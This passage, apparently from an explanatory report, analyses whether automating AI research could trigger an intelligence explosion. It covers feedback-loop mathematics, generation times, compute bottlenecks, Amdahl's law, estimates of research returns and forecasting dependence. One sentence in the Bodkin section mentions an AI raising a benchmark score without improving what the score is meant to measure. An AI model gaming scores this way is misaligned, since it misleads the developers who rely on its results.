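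With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the direct effect of existing technology on further progress contributes 1 − β = 0.5. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI's contribution to research by 1%, the loop through AI researchers contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates. If the same gain raised AI's contribution by only 0.5%, the loop would contribute 0.3, the total would be 0.8 and growth would slow. Shortages of data or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop this way. The elasticities can also change as AI advances, so a period of acceleration may end.

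The crowding exponent may not stay constant either. Jones's equation allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Better tools and better coordination raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. The outcome depends on how fast they do so:

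- If this limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

#### Efficiency and capability

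A model in which A measures efficiency describes a growing number of AIs doing research, rather than more intelligent AIs. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects to counting researchers this way because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

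If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Suppose people have to do 10% of the tasks, and more work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Then even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above 100 times what people would produce alone. Cutting the human share to 5% raises this ceiling to 400 times. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, which raises the ceiling, but developers have to spread the same supply of AI labour over more tasks.

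Suppose a 1% advance in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With an elasticity of substitution of σ, an explosion requires both λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β) to be above 1. AI never does every research task in this model, but an explosion is possible if the human share shrinks quickly enough. Full automation of research is therefore not strictly necessary for an explosion, and it is not sufficient either.

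### Acceleration without an asymptote

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

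If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, and Ord calls the growth *singular*. Otherwise, capability stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite only when p is above 1, as before.

The function f(A) = A·log A falls between the exponential and singular cases. Its percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so capability grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which also goes to infinity, though extremely slowly, so capability never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), in which capability squares at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 10^16 after four. After ten years it has more than a thousand digits. Squaring the logarithm, so that f(A) = A·(log A)², is enough to make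 capability reach infinity in finite time.

Ord gives an example of how A·log A could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows because they learn from one another. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A, their total contribution is proportional to A·log A. He concedes that this is a narrow case, which crowding or harder ideas could easily rule out. Acceleration without an asymptote becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each loop takes.

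### The length of each loop

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back to the microphone. A continuous model works well enough for steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

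In a model with discrete steps, each pass through the feedback loop adds f(A) to capability, A. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then more than three million. If each step takes a year, this growth takes five years, and capability is still finite, as it is after any finite number of steps. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

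A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many loops before some date. Ord calls the time that one loop takes the *generation time*, and his theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for singular growth:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the loops continue for ever.

Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many loops fit into a finite time, and loop times can shrink towards zero without meeting that condition. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Developers would complete about 12,000 loops in the first ten years, but only finitely many by any given date, so capability would stay finite even if every loop multiplied it by a huge factor. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite.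 Capability then reaches infinity within that time even if the loops add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those gains still add up to infinity.

Singular growth depends mainly on how fast the loops shorten, and much less on how much each one adds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner. A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that the loops are getting shorter either. If every loop takes a year and squares capability, the doubling time still shrinks towards zero.

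### Solomonoff's example

Ord illustrates a shrinking generation time with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers work to make computers faster, and the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

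| Doublings completed | Speed | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 |

After ten doublings, all the remaining doublings would happen within the next day and a half. In the continuous model, p = 2 gives the same doubling times. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that an asymptote still appears if computer speed rises with the square of the generation number instead of doubling with each generation, but not if it rises linearly.

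This is a simplified version of the original. In Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, human scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and the halving time falls to two years once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones. People also have to buy the machines. If c is the size of the research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys and R is the rate of spending, the equations are

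dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

Both c and x start at 1. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.6 years at R = 1, 11.1 years at R = 0.1 and 21.5 years at R = 0.01. The wait is less than five times as long with a hundredth of the spending, because the loop supplies most of the later growth.

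Solomonoff forecast growth of at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He didn't expect growth to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually show that equations are breaking down.

### What happens when loops can't get any shorter

Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. In Solomonoff's example, suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five still take 3.875 years, but the sixth, which originally took about three weeks, now takes a month, and so does every later one. At four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original version, it has risen only 64-fold in this one. From then on it doubles every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

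Ord thinks the feedback loop in AI research likely has a minimum cycle time. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software it uses to operate tools. Others take months, such as designing a better way to train models, or decades, such as developing the next generation of chipmaking machines. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advanced.

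In the scenario Ord considers plausible, growth is first exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the loops shorten and the growth rate climbs, so growth becomes super-exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, if each loop still improves capability by about the same percentage. Growth then slows to a plateau as room for improvement runs out.

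A minimum generation time doesn't always lead to exponential growth. If the percentage gain per loop kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential, though without a vertical asymptote. If each loop added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly.

The plateau could also come well below the limits of intelligence. Developers might reach the best possible silicon chips or neural networks without discovering much better kinds of technology, or they might lack the data to train some skills. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels of capability.

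An explosion limited in this way could still meet MTAIR's definition, but not the stricter one that Cunningham and colleagues use. Even a constant speedup can matter a great deal. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a numerical limit on growth from the same kind of delay. The model uses a reproduction number, much like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. This number compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If it is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but its growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number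 divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the extra improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however much other research effort developers add.

### The software and hardware routes

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* presumes that HLMI will cause an explosion unless something prevents it. HLMI can do research, so it should speed up the development of better AI along with everything else, unless AI research is a special case. In the software route, the presumption fails if any of the three conditions described earlier is not met.

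If improvements become steeply harder to find, β is high. Martin and Eth count difficulty as rising steeply if it grows exponentially or faster as intelligence increases. What this implies for an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each extra point of intelligence means a doubling of A, difficulty that grows exponentially with each point grows as a power of A, as in Jones's model. An explosion would still be possible if λ were greater than β.

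If AI capability has a ceiling not far above human level, the feedback loop might speed up progress at first, but progress would level off before capability had risen very far.

In Ord's model, physical processes that more intelligence can't speed up would set a minimum generation time. A minimum of an hour would still allow an extremely fast rise, but a minimum of a year might prevent anything that looked like an explosion. Martin and Eth consider how far progress depends on these processes to be a significant point of disagreement, and think their model should cover it in more detail.

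In the hardware route, HLMI designs better or cheaper chips, which can run more copies of HLMI, and those copies do more hardware research. The total capability of all the copies can explode even if no single copy becomes more intelligent. For this to happen, hardware progress must increase with the number of researchers, must not become steeply harder, and must still be far from its limits.

Davidson and colleagues divide this route into designing better chips and producing more of them. Production has an advantage, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories. That brings r to about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials would lower it. But production involves building factories, so each loop is likely to take much longer than in software.

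#### Only both together

Improvements in software and hardware might together cause an explosion even if improving either one while the other stayed fixed would not. Martin and Eth describe this possibility in their comments but do not include it in their model. In their example, high-level machine intelligence with a given generation of software and hardware produces the next generation of both, which together produce the following one even sooner.

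Suppose each doubling of cumulative research brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency (r = 0.6) and 0.7 doublings of hardware (r = 0.7). The number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware, so it doubles 1.3 times. Neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, because each r is below 1, but together they can, because the sum is above 1. Davidson and colleagues add the values of r for each loop involved in this way. Evidence that software alone is too weak to cause an explosion therefore doesn't rule out a slower explosion that also involves chips.

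Feedback loops at different organisations can also reinforce each other. Suppose that, in a version of Burtsev's model with several laboratories, two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Each laboratory's loop would die out alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The spread of ideas that Hanson expects to stop one project from pulling ahead could therefore help set off an explosion across the field.

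*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop to the technological one: higher output pays for more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### What the mathematics can't settle

Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a finite range can't settle the question. Suppose the exponent p is 1.5 until capability has risen a thousandfold and 0.9 after that. Early measurements would fit hyperbolic growth perfectly, but the loop would later weaken and the curve would have no asymptote. If the order were reversed, a loop that seemed to be dying down would become an explosion. Forecasting any explosion, with or without an asymptote, therefore requires assuming how the loop will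 behave beyond the range of the data.

A rising growth rate doesn't prove that capability is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise more than a thousandfold in the first year and a few trillionfold within two, but it would have no such asymptote.

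Small errors in estimating p matter most near the threshold. If capability is doubling yearly at the start, a tenfold gain takes 3.1 years at p = 1.05 and 3.5 years at p = 0.95. Ordinary noise in tests of AI could easily hide this difference of less than five months, but only the curve for p = 1.05 has a vertical asymptote, 29 years from the start.

The speed of progress also doesn't reliably show how strong the feedback loop is. Burtsev shows that heavy spending and a large human workforce can produce rapid progress while the reproduction number is below 1. That number can rise above 1 well before any acceleration becomes visible.

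Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and by how much developers can shorten the loop. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

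## Does AI research meet the conditions for an explosion?

Estimates of the returns to research for AI software fall on both sides of 1, the level above which the feedback loop accelerates once AI does the research. They are based on data from years when people did nearly all the research and the supply of chips kept growing. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI would do the research on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the returns could be quite different.

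### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress that the loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Such estimates compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that training a model to a given standard takes a third of the computing power it took a year before. If research effort also triples every year, each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency, and r is 1.

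Neither rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency growth, and the table shows what each would imply for r if research effort tripled every year. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
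| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The estimate of r depends just as much on the figure used for research effort. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. If efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.6 with effort doubling and 0.9 with effort growing as fast as computing capacity.

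Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1. They thought these estimates made an explosion hard to rule out, but that the measures of research inputs and outputs were too poor to settle the question.

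Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also had to guess how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Three years of progress in one would be a marked acceleration, but it might not be the near-vertical rise over a large range that MTAIR's definition requires.

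### How much does better AI add to research?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much a gain in efficiency adds to research effort, and they split the effect into two links. In their breakdown, acceleration sustains itself if

r × a × b > 1

where a is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and b is how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

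Past data put b at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

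Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made software engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

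That conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would have been about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

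Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger is more pessimistic than theirs, largely because the two estimates differ on how much AI helps today. At 9% per point, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. In a METR survey from spring 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures applied to AI research over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. His argument is therefore a reasonable account of the loop's average strength up to mid-2026. It is weaker as a forecast, because the loop could become several times stronger if each new model adds more to research than the last.

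#### The most uncertain link

In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors named the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model. Surveys measure how productive people feel with AI, but the model requires an estimate of how much extra research effort comes from one more point of capability. A randomised trial could measure this by giving some teams a better AI model than others.

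Spending gives an indirect estimate of how much each extra point on the index increases research effort. Older data suggest that one point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Under the paper's assumptions, multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in total research effort. With the 30% figure, the loop reaches the 15% threshold only when that share is about half, and with the 15% figure, only when it is all of research spending.

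Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share, but the share is rising rapidly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so we can infer little from the rise about whether it is now close to half.

### Experiments need computing power

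AI researchers spend much of their computing power on testing ideas. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. Whether this would stop the feedback loop depends on how well extra research labour can make up for limited computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.

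Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour can increasingly stand in for computing power, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research effort. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
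|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 330-fold |

In the left-hand column, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as research advances. Few people expect this, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

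In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the laboratories bought more of it per researcher. The strength of that response implied an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

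They then counted experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments. The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell, so an experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages.

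The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later estimate put experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs at the other 10%. A constant error in this ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

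Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could keep speeding them up. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that reach a fixed level of capability, because those need less computing power as software improves. It doesn't work if every idea has to be tested at the scale of the newest model. Better software gets more capability from the same computing power in both the experiment and the final training run, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still run only the same number of full-scale experiments.

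#### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also get more out of small experiments by designing them well and judging correctly which results will hold at larger scale. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments. Each model designed experiments on eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Sherburn compared how much computing power each model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score.

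The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. A laboratory that gained this much on all its experiments would in effect have more than twice as many chips. The efficiency of leading models on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

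The models' final scores show no such acceleration and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The difference may be because experts make most of their progress early. If their scores are barely rising by the end, they would need much more computing power to match a slightly better score, so a small gain in score counts as a large gain in efficiency. The test shows that AI can ease a shortage of computing power, but the three-month doubling time may exaggerate how quickly.

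Building more chips and data centres would ease the shortage directly. But progress would then depend on the slower feedback loop through hardware, which also requires electricity, finance and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data and skills that don't generalise

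The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the apparent improvement in software comes from filtering out poor training text and buying or making better examples. AI that writes excellent code would not help much if the next improvement depended on data that nobody had.

Filtering data gives a largely one-time gain. Examples and practice tasks for the later stages of training are easier to produce in quantity, and AI could help design them. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for reinforcement learning, so there may be room for improvement. Practice tasks are easiest to make where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

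A related objection is that AI may speed up work on one part of the software and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times more efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by just under half. Eliminating it would reduce the total by half, and progress would then stop unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

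Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least where testing an idea requires a large training run, such as designing a new kind of neural network. Some of the easy targets can improve only so much. For instance, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

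Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an AI agent that searches for better algorithms. According to Whitfill and Wu, it found improvements in 2025 that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. These improvements helped to build later models, but an explosion would need a long series of much larger gains.

A growth spurt could still lead to broader improvement. A system that is good only at raising benchmark scores might find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which could improve its other skills too. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in their note for METR that they had not found overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

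### Tasks that resist automation

Speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up nearly all the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people must do tasks that account for 10% of the original time, AI can make the whole process at most ten times faster, even if it does everything else instantly.

The share of work that AI can take over is rising fast. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. By September, AI at OpenAI was routinely completing research tasks that would take days for staff to do.

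Under Amdahl's law, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35 if the 26% took no human time and nothing else became faster. The factor would be 10 with 90% automated and 100 with 99% automated, so most of the benefit comes from automating the last tasks. In practice AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, so the speedup could be larger than 1.35.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the last tasks will be automated in the same way as earlier ones. In a comment on Anthropic's chart of automation levels, he argued that people can hand a job to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but that the work between such jobs is hard to formalise and still essential. AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams. These teams ship products moderately faster, but they still need people, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. Narayanan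 expects the same in AI research, with no sudden change as automation approaches 100%.

He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike. Laboratories may then mistake a large volume of output for progress.

A commenter on *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid explosion, answered the general argument with a thought experiment in which the thousand best mathematicians are each copied a billion times and every copy runs at a thousand times human speed. The commenter expected mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster, because the copies could do, or learn to do, every task in mathematical research. Amdahl's law would no longer apply, since no task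 would be left for ordinary people.

This reply is sound for an AI that matches the best researchers at everything. It doesn't show that such an AI is near, and the example deliberately leaves out computing power, which AI research needs much more than mathematics does. Before full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of work done by humans shrinks, as in Tadepalli's model. Narayanan's case therefore depends on the work between tasks remaining hard to automate for years, not just being automated last.

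### How well does AI do research now?

AI models do best on problems with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but have low success rates at complex debugging. Favaro and Clark compared research decisions by Claude with those of Anthropic's researchers. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

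The evidence on more open-ended work is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), in which AI-generated ideas for AI research scored well against human ones. They also cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

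Narayanan reports that his group's work on AI agents doing open-ended research also found that the agents were limited in creativity, judgment and other areas. He thinks AI might overcome these limits in the near future.

Judging research ideas is also difficult for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs for which the researchers' preferences were strong and fairly consistent. Other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The proposals concerned safety research and were written by an AI model, so the result may not apply to research on making AI more capable.

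These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because an AI could take over most of the tasks a laboratory delegates and still choose poor directions for a research programme. When a laboratory delegates a task, someone has usually already decided that it is worth doing and knows roughly what success would look like. But Fable 5 is no longer the newest Claude model, so AI's research judgment may already have improved.

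### How one assumption moves the forecast

The AI Futures Project has twice changed its view of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the work. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected a smaller speedup before that point. In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier because the speedup seemed to have arrived.

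In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a *superhuman AI researcher* is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

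The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They used several methods to work out what it implied.

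| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in productivity per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
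| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most extend a few months of rapid change, much of it at one company. Several also leave out the effect of further automation, which would bring the dates forward. Narayanan looked at the same kind of automation figures and expected no sudden change, so the extrapolation works only if the remaining tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

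Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption about those remaining tasks. The model, which Bodkin derived from the AI Futures Project's, treats research as three steps. Researchers test ideas at a small scale, run the best one at full scale, and hope that the higher score means a better product. Two kinds of judgment are involved:

- *Transfer* is judging which small-scale results will hold at full scale. A developer can check this by running the larger experiment, so AI gets clear feedback to learn from.
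- *Validity* is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value. This is much harder to check, because an AI may have found a way to raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

In the AI Futures Project's model, research judgment improves by three standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At that rate, an AI with the judgment of a median researcher would match the best researcher in a thousand after about one such year. Bodkin uses the same rate for transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for validity, so the same improvement in validity would take about six such years.

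If both kinds of judgment improve at the faster rate, Bodkin's model predicts AI that surpasses top experts at virtually every task by June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If judgment of validity improves at the slower rate, which is one-sixth as fast, the date moves back only 20 months, to February 2029. The delay is this short because gains in the easier parts of research continue to compound, so progress still accelerates.

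Bodkin gives one reason to expect the slower rate, citing the writer Tom Reed. Reed thinks most of the data AI needs to become superintelligent outside coding will become available only as people use AI throughout the economy. If so, developers can't get it simply by running more experiments in a laboratory.

Existing tests measure different parts of Bodkin's model. *TasteVal* gives the AI a fixed problem and a score to aim for, so the AI's rapid improvement is evidence about the kind of judgment that developers can check. *TASTE* comes closer to measuring validity, and AI is still well behind human researchers on it. But a score of 60% in one test measures only Fable 5's performance in August 2026. To estimate the rate of improvement, researchers would need to run the same test on successive models, using problems whose real value people could check later.

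## How does an answer to one question bear on the other?

Whether AI capability will jump and whether there will be an intelligence explosion are logically separate questions, but their answers can still be related, just as knowing a person's height improves a guess about their weight without determining it. Evidence for a jump should change a forecaster's probability of an intelligence explosion if the two share a cause or if one can cause the other.

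### Why forecasters shouldn't simply multiply

Suppose a forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 50% and a jump a probability of 20%. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Now suppose a jump has a 35% chance if there is an explosion and a 5% chance if there isn't. The overall probabilities are still 50% and 20%, but the probability of both rises to 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%, and the probabilities of the other three combinations change too.

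| | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 17.5% |
| Explosion only | 40% | 32.5% |
| Jump only | 10% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 40% | 47.5% |

If the right-hand column is correct, a forecaster who multiplies probabilities as if the two questions were independent will overestimate the probability of a jump without an explosion by a factor of four, and will put the probability of both at little more than half its true value. The forecaster can't detect this mistake from the two overall probabilities alone, because they are compatible with any probability of both from 0 to 20%.

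Dependence also changes what a forecaster should conclude from how HLMI arrives. In the right-hand column, a jump would be strong evidence for an explosion, raising its probability from 50% to 87.5%. Arrival without a jump would be only weak evidence against one, lowering the probability to about 41%.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the difficulty of making AI more intelligent as the main factor that affects both the chance of a discontinuity and the chance of an intelligence explosion. The first depends on the difficulty around HLMI, and the second on how steeply the difficulty rises beyond it. Martin and Eth estimate the difficulty in both ranges from the same analogies, such as human evolution, machine learning and past cultural transitions. Someone who concludes from human evolution that intelligence is easy to improve will probably consider both a discontinuity and an intelligence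 explosion more likely.

A shared cause can make jumps and explosions correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose gains in intelligence are equally likely to be easy or hard. If they are easy, an explosion has an 80% chance and a jump 35%. If they are hard, the chances are 20% and 5%. If jumps and explosions are independent within each case, the chance of both is 28% in the easy case and 1% in the hard case, which averages to 14.5%. Multiplying the overall chances of 50% and 20% would give only 10%. A forecaster can avoid this error by calculating the chance of both separately for each assumption about difficulty and then averaging.

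The dependence could also be weaker than in these examples, or negative. If AI speeds up research well before HLMI, developers are more likely to build many intermediate systems, which makes a jump to HLMI less likely. Christiano's forecast of an explosion without a jump relies partly on this early acceleration.

### When a jump starts an explosion

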